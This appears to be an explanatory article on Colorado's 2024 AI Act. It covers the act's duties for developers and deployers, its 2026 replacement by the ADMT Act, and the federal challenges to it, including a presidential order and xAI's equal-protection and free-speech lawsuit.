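# The Colorado AI Act and federal preemption of state AI laws

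## What did the Colorado AI Act require, and of whom?

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, was a 2024 law on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and other important services. Colorado never implemented it, as Cobun Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC* (2026). Legislators first delayed its duties from February to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler recounts in *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the state replaced it with a narrower law on automated decision-making technology, the ADMT Act (Senate Bill 26-189), due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

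The original bill was introduced on April 10, 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When the bill passed, the advocacy group Consumer Reports expected it to become the first US law to protect consumers from high-risk AI across a wide range of uses (*Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*).

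### The decisions and companies it covered

Most of the act's duties depended on the term "consequential decision." As enacted, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines this as a decision with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident gets a service, or on its cost or terms. The services fall into eight fields: education, employment, financial and lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Refusing someone a mortgage qualifies, and offering one at a worse rate can too.

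An AI system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A system was a substantial factor if its output assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, even without determining it. This included any AI-generated score, prediction or recommendation about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision, so a company could not avoid the law just by having an employee give final approval.

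The act excluded some systems from its definition of high-risk AI, such as those intended for a narrow procedural task. It also excluded 18 everyday technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and chatbots that answer questions under a policy against harmful content. But a listed technology lost its exclusion if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision, which was also the test for being high-risk. An AI-driven spreadsheet that ranked prospective tenants, for example, would still have been high-risk.

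The act imposed duties on developers and deployers doing business in Colorado. A developer was a company that built an AI system, or deliberately changed one in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. A deployer was a company that used a high-risk system. A company that built and used its own hiring software was both, but it had to write the developer's documentation only if it also supplied the software to an unaffiliated deployer.

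### What developers and deployers owed

Developers and deployers both owed reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The term meant unlawful differential treatment or impact, on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability, that results from the use of an AI system. Because reasonable care is a standard of conduct, a company could meet it even if discrimination still occurred. A company that carried out the act's more specific duties gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which the attorney general would have had to overcome with evidence in an enforcement case. Breaking any of those duties was also a violation in its own right.

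The Act mainly required a developer to inform its customers, the deployers, about its high-risk system. The developer had to give them a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and known harmful ones, a high-level summary of the training data, the system's known limitations, and an account of how it had tested the system for performance and discrimination. It also had to explain how a person should monitor the system in use. It had to summarize the kinds of high-risk system it offered, and how it managed their risks, on its website or in a public inventory. It could leave trade secrets out of any of these disclosures.

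If a developer's own testing showed that a system in use had caused algorithmic discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, the developer had 90 days to disclose the risk to the attorney general and to every deployer it knew of. The same deadline applied if the developer received a credible report of discrimination from a deployer.

Each deployer needed a risk management program. The attorney general would judge the program against a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, with allowance for the deployer's size and the sensitivity of its data. Each deployer also had to complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of a system's purpose, data, performance, monitoring and discrimination risks. It had to do this when it put the system to use, at least once a year after that, and within 90 days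 after a substantial modification became available. An assessment written for another law counted if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect. Separately, the deployer had to check every year that the system was not causing algorithmic discrimination.

Any company offering an AI system intended to interact with consumers, whether or not the system was high-risk, had to make sure consumers knew they were dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person.

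### One rejected loan

A hypothetical case shows how these duties fit together. Suppose the act is in effect and Maria, who lives in Denver, applies for a $12,000 car loan. The lender is an online finance company with 300 employees and no connection to a bank. It licenses a scoring model from a software company. The model gives Maria a low score, and a loan officer who relies on the score turns her down.

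By the time Maria applies, the software company has given the lender its documentation, and the lender has used it to write an impact assessment. Before making the decision, the lender must tell her that a high-risk AI system will be a substantial factor in it. The lender must also describe the system in plain language, state its purpose and the nature of the decision, and provide its own contact details. If Colorado's privacy law lets her opt out of this kind of profiling, the lender must tell her that too.

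The refusal triggers a second set of duties. The lender must give Maria its principal reasons, including how and to what degree the AI contributed, what type of data the system processed and where the data came from. The Act sets no deadline in days for this explanation. If the lender cites her payment history, and that history includes someone else's missed payment, Maria can have the error corrected. She can also appeal, and the appeal must allow for human review if technically feasible, but the lender does not have to change its decision.

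The software company has duties to the lender, the public and the attorney general, but almost none to Maria. If the lender's annual review finds that the model has caused algorithmic discrimination, the lender has 90 days to notify the attorney general. If the lender also sends the software company a credible report of the discrimination, the company has 90 days to warn the attorney general and every other lender it knows is using the model.

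A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could skip the risk program, impact assessment, annual review and website statement if it met three conditions. It had to use the system only for purposes the developer had disclosed, not train the system on the deployer's own data, and give consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. A lender that qualified would still have owed reasonable care, and would still have owed Maria notice, an explanation, and opportunities for correction and appeal.

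### Enforcement and penalties

Maria could not have sued under the act, which gave the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce it and ruled out private lawsuits based on it. She would have kept any claim she had under other discrimination laws, and the lender could not have used the act's presumption of reasonable care to defend against that claim.

Violations counted as deceptive trade practices under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which set the penalties. According to the legal reference site FindLaw, as of January 2025 that law allowed up to $20,000 per violation, with a separate violation for each consumer or transaction, and up to $50,000 where the victim was an elderly person. A lender that failed to notify 1,000 applicants would have faced a maximum of $20 million at the lower rate, though a court could have ordered far less.

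A company had a defense if it discovered and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with a recognized risk management framework. The company had to prove that it met these conditions. Because only one office could enforce the act, enforcement would have depended largely on that office's willingness to bring cases and its budget. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, supported the bill but warned that it would "need to be aggressively enforced."

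### Disparate impact and the word "unlawful"

Maria's refusal alone cannot show whether the model discriminates, so the lender has to compare groups. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and the lender uses the same cutoff score for everyone without considering their group. It approves 50 applicants from the first group and 30 from the second. The second group's approval rate of 30% is 20 percentage points lower than the first group's 50%, and is 60% of that rate.

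Lawyers call this disparate impact, which means that a neutral practice has an unequal effect on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, the model might reward long residence at one address, and people in the second group might move more often. It would be disparate treatment if the lender deliberately set a higher cutoff for the second group.

The 50–30 split would not by itself have been algorithmic discrimination, because the Act's definition included the word "unlawful". Where US law recognizes disparate impact claims, courts generally consider the reason for a gap as well as its size. Under federal employment law, for instance, an employer can defend a practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, and a worker can respond that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need. By similar reasoning, a lender would be in a better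 position if length of residence predicted repayment well than if it added almost nothing to the prediction.

The act did not define "unlawful." The natural reading is that it covered only unequal treatment or impact that some other law forbade, in which case it banned no new outcome. But it did add a duty to look for possible discrimination. Reasonable care extended to foreseeable risks, so a lender that saw the 50–30 split would have had good reason to investigate it before anyone knew whether it was lawful. Some companies might well have narrowed such gaps, even lawful ones, just to avoid the question of whether they were lawful.

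The act also excluded some uses of AI from what counted as discrimination. A company could test its own system for discrimination, and it could use a high-risk system for the sole purpose of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." A lender, for example, could have used AI to find and invite applicants from a group that rarely applied. The wording covers widening the pool, but it would be a stretch to read it as covering the choice of whom to approve from that pool.

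### How far it spanned sectors

The act covered eight fields, but it gave special treatment to several industries with their own regulators.

The act gave insurers the most relief. An insurer was "in full compliance" with the act if it was subject to Colorado's existing insurance statute on algorithms and the rules under it, and so was a developer that was subject to those requirements and whose system an insurer used. That statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado SB 169* (2021), forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or disability. From October 15, 2025, the state's insurance regulator extended its requirements for governing such models to private auto insurers and health benefit plans, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework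 Regulation* (2025).

The insurance industry lobbied for its exemption. Hall & Evans, a law firm that lobbied for the industry, complained in its *2024 End of Session Report* (2024) that the bill as introduced would have put insurers under two regulators for the same data. The report credits the firm and other lobbyists with getting most of the industry exempted. Read literally, the exemption's phrase "full compliance" may have covered an insurer's hiring software as well as its pricing models. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) closed that gap by limiting the exemption to the practice of insurance and keeping insurers' employment decisions under the ADMT Act.

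Banks and credit unions faced a harder test for exemption. A state or federal regulator had to examine them under published guidance or regulations that applied to high-risk AI and were at least substantially equivalent to Colorado's requirements. Those rules also had to require them to audit their AI regularly for compliance with discrimination law and to mitigate any algorithmic discrimination. Legislators named no guidance that met this standard, and they put the burden of proving an exemption on the company claiming it. Maria's online lender had no tie to a bank, so it could not use this exemption.

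The act's health care exemption was narrow. It applied to "covered entities" under HIPAA, the 1996 federal health privacy law, which include most hospitals and health insurers. But it covered them only when they provided AI-generated health care recommendations that a health care provider had to act on and that were "not considered to be high risk." Most of the act's duties applied only to high-risk systems anyway, so the exemption excused covered entities from few of them. A hospital using AI to decide which patients got an appointment or to screen job applicants would still have had to comply.

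The act also exempted systems that a federal agency had approved, such as a medical device cleared by the Food and Drug Administration, and systems that met federal standards at least substantially equivalent to Colorado's. It exempted most AI acquired for the federal government too, unless the AI was used in decisions about employment or housing.

The act therefore applied across sectors, with a broad exemption for insurance and a conditional one for banking. Ordinary employers, landlords, private schools and non-bank lenders got no industry exemption, so they would have had to meet the new duties in addition to the laws that already governed them.

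### When federal law displaces state law

Under the Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the US Constitution, the Constitution and valid federal laws are "the supreme Law of the Land" and prevail over state laws that conflict with them. This displacement of state law is called preemption.

In express preemption, Congress states in a statute that federal law overrides certain state laws. For example, it might bar states from regulating the use of AI in lending. Courts then have to decide what the statute covers, such as whether "lending" includes debt collection or whether a general state law against discrimination counts as regulating AI.

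Conflict preemption needs no such clause. It arises when a company cannot obey both laws, as when a federal statute forbids a lender to reveal the source of its data and a state statute requires it. It can also arise when obeying both is possible but the state law stands as an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. Obstacle claims are harder to predict, since judges first have to decide what Congress's purpose was. (Courts recognize a related form, field preemption, where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room to add to it.)

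The Colorado AI Act reduced the chance of a direct conflict with federal law. It provided that nothing in the act restricted a company's ability to comply with federal law, and it excused companies from disclosing information that federal law protected. A lender facing the two contradictory statutes in the example above could have withheld its data source without breaking Colorado's law.

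## Why did Colorado delay the law and then replace it?

Governor Polis had doubts about the Colorado AI Act when he signed it, and within a month its sponsor had agreed to revise it. Legislators failed to agree on changes in the spring of 2025. They failed again that August and delayed the act instead, then passed a replacement in May 2026.

### A signature "with reservations"

The act passed the Senate by 28 votes to 7 and the House by 41 to 22. About six House Democrats joined most Republicans in voting no, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). The main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with Connecticut senator James Maroney on identical bills that other states could copy. Then Connecticut's governor said he would veto that state's version, and Rodriguez had to drop his bill or go ahead alone.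 Polis's administration had urged Rodriguez to set up a task force instead.

Polis signed partly because the act would not take effect until February 2026, which he said left "ample time for any improvements," as The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. In a letter to legislators, he objected that discrimination laws "generally focus on prohibiting intentional discriminatory conduct," while this one regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent," according to Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024). This overstated how new the act was, because federal employment law already allows disparate impact claims and the act covered only "unlawful" impacts. But Polis had a point about the duty of care, which required companies to look for unintended effects before anyone complained.

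He also disliked the "complex compliance regime" the act created for developers and deployers, and he thought a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation and competition. He wanted Congress to override state laws with one national rule. In 2025, a US House committee proposed a moratorium on state AI regulation that would have suspended the act. The governor had signed the act, but his office told the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, that he supported preempting state law "for several years to give Congress time to figure this out." Attorney General Phil Weiser, who was supposed to enforce the act, was one of 40 attorneys general who opposed the moratorium, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

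The two men had agreed on more in June 2024. On June 13 Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez published a joint letter promising to narrow the act before it took effect. They proposed limiting it to the riskiest systems and putting its duties on developers rather than on small companies using someone else's software. They also wanted to replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact. A consumer's right of appeal would become a right to complain to the attorney general, so a rejected borrower like Maria could no longer make the lender review its decision. Weiser's signature was a surprise because his office had told legislators that the bill contained too few safeguards.

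### Objections and replies

The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, told Polis before he signed that the act's definition of AI could cover all software. It also objected to the appeals, arguing that applicants can't tell whether an algorithm discriminated against them, so they would appeal any rejection "simply because it was adverse."

The complaint about the definition was weaker than it sounds, because most of the act's duties applied only to high-risk systems. The complaint about appeals was more serious, at least for a lender that turns down thousands of people a year. But if Maria can't tell whether the model treated her unfairly, a right to appeal only proven discrimination wouldn't help her, which helps explain why appeals had to be open to everyone.

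Consumer advocates replied that AI was already producing discrimination in background checks, resume screening and car insurance, and many thought the act was too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, criticized its enforcement provisions and its exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets. He still thought it was a reasonable result for a bill that grew out of a model law from Workday, a human resources software company. Workday said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. It congratulated Polis on the act and hoped other states would align with it, so not all technology companies opposed the law.

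TechNet, an industry group, warned that Colorado could end up regulating AI alone if Congress did nothing. Rodriguez had tried to avoid a patchwork of state laws through identical bills in Colorado and Connecticut, but that plan failed when Connecticut's bill did.

Associations of school boards and school executives said they could not afford to comply by February 2026, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. Polis also began citing high costs for state and local government, according to the law firm Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Lenders already have to explain a refusal under federal credit law, so Maria could have received two explanations of the same decision, written to different standards. Large health care companies were among the heaviest lobbyists in 2025, and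 the Colorado Hospital Association later backed the replacement law.

There was little hard evidence on what the act would cost. The Reason Foundation cited an estimate of about $20,000 per company for the first year, from a post by Will Rinehart for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rinehart had estimated the hours of compliance work required by a California law on automated decisions, which applied to larger businesses, so the figure is at best a rough guide to costs in Colorado. Jonathan Singer of the Boulder Chamber said he had talked with businesses that were pausing expansions or considering a move out of state. His account is anecdotal, and the businesses had an interest in changing the law.

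### The deal that collapsed in August 2025

The first serious attempt to amend the act, Senate Bill 25-318, would have delayed it to 2027, narrowed its definition of algorithmic discrimination and removed some reporting duties. The bill would also have exempted small businesses with less than $10 million in investment and $5 million in revenue. It had some support in both parties but died in May 2025. Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 act with Rodriguez, then blocked a last-minute delay with a filibuster.

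Consumer groups and the state's AFL-CIO, a labor federation, blamed the companies for the impasse. In a joint brief reported by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, they wrote that "Big Tech and venture capital groups" had "moved the goalposts during negotiations." They argued that weakening or delaying the act would hurt workers as well as consumers.

Polis put the act on the agenda again in August, at a special session he had called mainly to close a budget gap of about $750 million. Rodriguez thought a few days was too little time for it. Legislators introduced four bills. One would have replaced the act with a general ban on discrimination by any technology, another would have limited the act to employment and public safety, and a third would have kept only minimal disclosure requirements. The fourth was Rodriguez's, and more than 100 companies and organizations hired roughly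 150 lobbyists to shape it, according to an Axios Denver count cited in *Colorado’s AI Act*, by the lawyer Michael Simon.

Rodriguez's bill, SB 25B-004, would have replaced the act with a shorter set of disclosure duties. During the negotiations he dropped a requirement that deployers list the 20 personal characteristics that had most influenced an adverse decision. By Sunday night, August 24, Democratic leaders believed they had a deal. It would have let people correct information about themselves, as the Kiowa County Press reported, and changed how liability was divided between developers and deployers.

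The deal collapsed over the liability clause. Under joint and several liability, a person harmed by two companies can collect the full amount from either one. Suppose a court awards a rejected borrower $50,000 and finds the lender 90% at fault and the software company 10%. The software company could have to pay the whole $50,000 and then try to recover $45,000 from the lender. If the lender had gone bankrupt, the software company would bear the loss. The rule appeals to consumers because they don't have to work out which company caused the harm, but developers can end up paying for misuse they don't control.

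Rodriguez removed safe harbors that had protected companies in some circumstances, and by Monday morning the companies had turned against the bill. Loren Furman, who leads the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, said the changes would have made Colorado "the only state in the country" with such a liability system. But Titone said of the companies' refusal, "They don't want to be responsible," The Colorado Sun (2025) reported.

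Rodriguez told the Senate that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together and that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability," according to another report by The Colorado Sun (2025). His account leaves out part of the opposition. The Colorado Chamber represents many kinds of businesses, and The Sum & Substance described a backlash from public bodies as well as industry.

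After the deal fell through, Rodriguez cut his bill down to a delay. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moves the act's effective date from February 1, 2026, to June 30, 2026, and leaves its duties unchanged. The bill passed the House 48–14, and 12 of the 14 votes against it came from Democrats, some of whom thought the legislature was giving in to the technology lobby. The Colorado Sun reports the Senate vote as 29–3, while The Sum & Substance reports it as 32–2. Titone took her name off the bill in protest, and Polis signed it on August 28.

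Simon saw the outcome as a defeat for the industry, which had spent heavily and won a delay of only about five months. He also thought the politics had turned against any major rewrite in 2026, but Colorado replaced the law less than a year later.

### The 2026 replacement

Polis's office turned to a policy working group facilitated by the consultant Berrick Abramson. Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced SB 26-189, the ADMT Act, on May 1, 2026. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14.

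The coalition behind the replacement bill was very different from the one in 2024. At a Senate hearing on May 5, the Colorado Technology Association and the ACLU of Colorado both testified in favor, as did representatives of hospitals, school executives and a teachers' union. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists no witnesses who opposed the bill outright. Several groups asked for amendments, including the Colorado Chamber, the credit data industry, a communications workers' union and Consumer Reports, which had supported the original act.

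At the signing of the replacement bill, Rodriguez said the 2024 law "was pretty aggressive" and that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

| | Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) | ADMT Act (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope test | Output assists in a consequential decision and could alter it | Output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
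| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Impact assessments | At first use, every year and after major changes | None |
| Notices | Notice before the decision, reasons after a refusal | General notice before the decision, explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
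| Sector exemptions | Broad for insurers, conditional for banks, narrow for health care | Insurance practice exempt, with special provisions for health care, lenders, schools and medical devices |
| Liability | Attorney general enforces, no private suits under the act | Same, plus rules on dividing fault in suits under existing discrimination law |
| Cure period | None, but a defense for companies that found and fixed violations themselves | 60 days where a cure is possible, until 2030 |

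The biggest loss from replacing the law is the duty to look for discrimination. Maria's lender might have found the gap in approval rates through the annual review that the Colorado AI Act required. Under the ADMT Act, she can get an explanation and have a person reconsider her case, but one applicant's file can't reveal such a gap. Discrimination law still applies to the lender, but it's now not much use until someone suspects a problem.

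The new law is stricter in a few respects. It sets a deadline for explaining a refusal, which the 2024 act did not. The 2024 act also said little about what human review involved, whereas the Colorado General Assembly now requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision, considers the underlying evidence and "does not default to the system output." Zweifel-Keegan points out that the ADMT Act also has no exemption for small companies. This matters less now because the duties small deployers could skip under the old act no longer exist for anyone.

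Some of the changes address particular complaints. A lender can use its federal credit notice to satisfy Colorado's notice requirement if the notice contains everything Colorado requires. Schools can use their existing procedures for student records. The replacement law no longer covers legal services, one of the original eight fields.

Legislators left out the liability clause that had ended the August deal and wrote rules for dividing fault between developers and deployers. They also voided contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A software vendor with more bargaining power than its customers therefore can't use its standard contract to make them pay for the vendor's own discrimination.

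### How much did federal pressure matter?

By May 2026 the Colorado AI Act had powerful opponents outside the state. The president had criticized it by name in a December 2025 order. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. This opposition does not by itself show that Colorado replaced the law because of federal pressure.

Federal pressure is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Polis's objections, the joint letter, the failed bill of spring 2025 and the August delay all came before the order. The joint letter also foreshadowed the main change in the 2026 law, the move away from duties companies had to carry out in advance. Lobbying inside Colorado, much of it by national companies and trade groups, explains the content of the replacement better than federal pressure does.

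Federal pressure may have had more to do with the timing. Legislators had repeatedly failed to agree in 2025, and then 34 of 35 senators voted for a replacement about a month after xAI sued. The new law removed the duties on algorithmic discrimination at the center of that suit, and EPIC noted that this could make some or all of the claims moot. But legislators would have been in a hurry anyway, since the old act was due to take effect on June 30 and their regular session ended in mid-May. The lawsuit probably also made consumer groups more willing to accept a weaker law, because a court might have left them with nothing. That is an inference, though, and Rodriguez explained the change by saying that the first law had gone too far.

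### Rules and enforcement in December 2026

The ADMT Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by January 1, 2027. Weiser's office published a first draft on August 11 and asked the public to help choose between two tests for when a tool is covered. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips said the choice would decide whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools. The office promised a revised draft by September 23, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, but the revision is dated October 6.

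At the October 26 public hearing, business groups complained about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing law, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations under them. Weiser's office had kept the January 1 date and offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Jordan Crenshaw (2026) replied for the Chamber that such a statement would not bind future enforcement decisions. He also objected that the office had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. EPIC, by contrast, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

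The office does not appear to have published final rules by early December. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) says the January 1 start depends on the rules being finished, but the ADMT Act's section on developers' duties gives the date without that condition. Either way, the 60-day cure period would prevent the attorney general from bringing a case over a curable violation before March 2027.

By then Colorado will have a different attorney general. Weiser won the election for governor on November 3 and will succeed Polis early in 2027 (Paul, 2026, *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx*). Jena Griswold, Colorado's Democratic secretary of state, won the race to replace Weiser as attorney general, according to an election-night projection in KOAA News 5's *Democrat Jena Griswold projected to become Colorado’s next Attorney General* (2026). She will decide whether to keep Weiser's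 promise of leniency.

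## What did the Trump administration and xAI object to, and how strong is their case?

In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump complained that state AI laws create 50 different sets of rules, push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and sometimes regulate beyond a state's borders. Colorado's was the only state law he singled out. He wrote that its ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025).

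The order did not and could not void Colorado's law. A president can use an order to direct federal agencies but generally can't use one to displace state law, according to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the legal research group LawAI. Displacing state law takes an act of Congress or a regulation from an agency that Congress has given that power.

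### What the order set in motion

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department set it up in a memo dated January 9, 2026, according to S&P Global. The Commerce Department had until March 11 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws but had announced no list by April 24, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

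Several of the order's other measures depended on the list. States on it would lose access to the roughly $21 billion of a $42.45 billion federal broadband program that was not going to building networks. Trump also told agencies to consider similar conditions on other grants. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, but its 90-day deadline would start only when the list came out.

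The agency that runs the broadband program postponed its funding guidance in March (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026) and still had not issued any by late June (Community Networks, *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission also missed its March deadline for a statement on when federal law overrides state rules that alter a model's "truthful outputs." In July the administration issued a proposal that cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

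Bullock thought the funding threat had the most potential to change what states did. He gave states a decent chance of winning in court, because Congress had set a formula for distributing the broadband money and had not told the agency to withhold it over AI laws. But the broadband statute makes the agency's decisions unusually hard to challenge, and a state could wait years for its money even if it won. Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI despite the threat, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

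### The lawsuit

Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Attorney General Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026. It argued that the Colorado AI Act violated constitutional protections for free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026). The complaint quotes criticism of the act by Governor Polis, Weiser himself and four other prominent Colorado Democrats, according to News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. The quotations are awkward for Weiser, but criticism of the act as policy doesn't show that it is unconstitutional.

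The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24. It had never before intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The legal site LexBlog says the department acted through the new task force, though the department's announcement did not mention it.

Both of the department's counts rest on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits states' power to treat people differently by race or sex. One count challenges the duty to prevent unintended disparate impact, and the other challenges the act's exception for diversity. Neither is a preemption claim, though Trump's order had suggested suing on that ground. Bullock had doubted that preemption suits would get far without significant new federal rules on AI. The department may also have chosen equal protection because the Civil Rights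 Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join private suits that raise equal protection claims about race or sex.

If a court found the act preempted, Congress could change federal law to allow such an act. But if the duty to prevent disparate impact violated equal protection, no state could impose a similar duty. Federal disparate impact laws would be at risk too, because essentially the same constitutional standard applies to the federal government.

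Weiser has not had to answer these claims in court, because a stay suspended the case's deadlines less than three weeks after xAI sued. Most of his likely replies would come from the act's wording and earlier Supreme Court decisions. Bullock wrote before the suit and did not discuss equal protection. He considers the act "a pretty bad law," which makes his doubts about the legal attacks on it more persuasive.

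### Did the act make companies design by race?

The Justice Department (2026) objected that the act required companies to prevent even unintentional disparate impact. This duty violates equal protection only if it pushes companies into treating people differently by race. If it does, a court would apply strict scrutiny, a test states rarely pass. Colorado would have to show that it had a compelling reason for the rule and that the rule closely fit that reason.

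The weak point is the claim that preventing disparate impact means treating people differently by race. The act required only reasonable care, and it covered only "unlawful" impacts. Under the business necessity defense, Maria's lender could probably keep using length of residence if it predicted repayment well. If it added almost nothing to the prediction, the lender could drop it for everyone. Suppose approvals then fell from 50 to 48 out of 100 in one group and rose from 30 to 40 in the other. The lender had to count applicants by group to find the problem, but the new model still applies the same rule to every applicant.

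Adding ten points to the score of everyone in the second group would be very different, because that is differential treatment, which the act also covered when it was unlawful. Federal law has specifically banned adjusting test scores by race in hiring since 1991. So the act gave companies a reason to avoid the crudest kind of race-conscious design.

The same reasoning rebuts most of Trump's charge about false results. Bullock points out that nothing in the act appeared to require an untruthful output. Since the act covered only unlawful impacts, it could have required an untruthful output only if another valid law already required it. A stronger complaint is that a lender might drop a useful predictor to avoid an investigation, making its scores less accurate. That could well have happened, but it would have resulted from the lender's caution and doesn't show that Colorado required anyone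 to discriminate.

Current precedent favors Colorado. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under federal housing law, but warned that without proper limits such claims could push defendants toward racial quotas. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it ruled for white and Hispanic firefighters after New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well. But it also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Checking a scoring model before using it is closer to designing a fair test than to throwing out the results of one.

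The department's best hope is that the Supreme Court changes the law. In *Ricci*, Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate impact rules are compatible with equal protection. The present Court ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023 and may be more receptive to the department's argument. But the Court would find it hard to strike down Colorado's duty on this ground and leave federal employment law intact, because the Colorado act borrowed its idea of unlawful impact from such laws.

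### Did the diversity exception authorize discrimination?

The department called the exception a "carveout for discriminatory algorithms" meant to advance diversity or redress historic discrimination. xAI likewise called it a race-based double standard, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The department omitted an important limit: the system's sole purpose had to be widening the pool.

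The department's example is a hiring algorithm that disadvantages white applicants. The exception could cover an employer that uses an algorithm to decide who sees a job advertisement, so that more Black engineers apply. But if the employer uses it to rank applicants, and it marks white applicants down, the exception shouldn't apply, because the employer is then choosing from the pool.

Even when the exception applied, it protected the employer only from the Colorado AI Act. White applicants could still sue under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else.

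The department's count against the exception looks stronger than its count against the duty of care. Colorado had treated some uses of race more leniently than others because of their purpose, and the Supreme Court has become very skeptical of diversity as a justification for that. Targeted advertising can also deprive people of an opportunity, for example if white engineers never see a job ad. Colorado could reply that the exception names no race and that outreach is not a hiring decision. Winning this count might have achieved little, because a court could probably have struck out the exception and left the rest of the act in force.

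### Is a score speech, and did the act cover Grok?

xAI argued that the act would force it to change what Grok says to fit Colorado's views on fairness. Complying would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model," in the words quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. xAI relied on two recent Supreme Court cases, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it ruled that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples.

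NetChoice, the technology trade group from the first case, supports xAI. It argues that every stage of AI development involves "subjective, protected editorial judgments."

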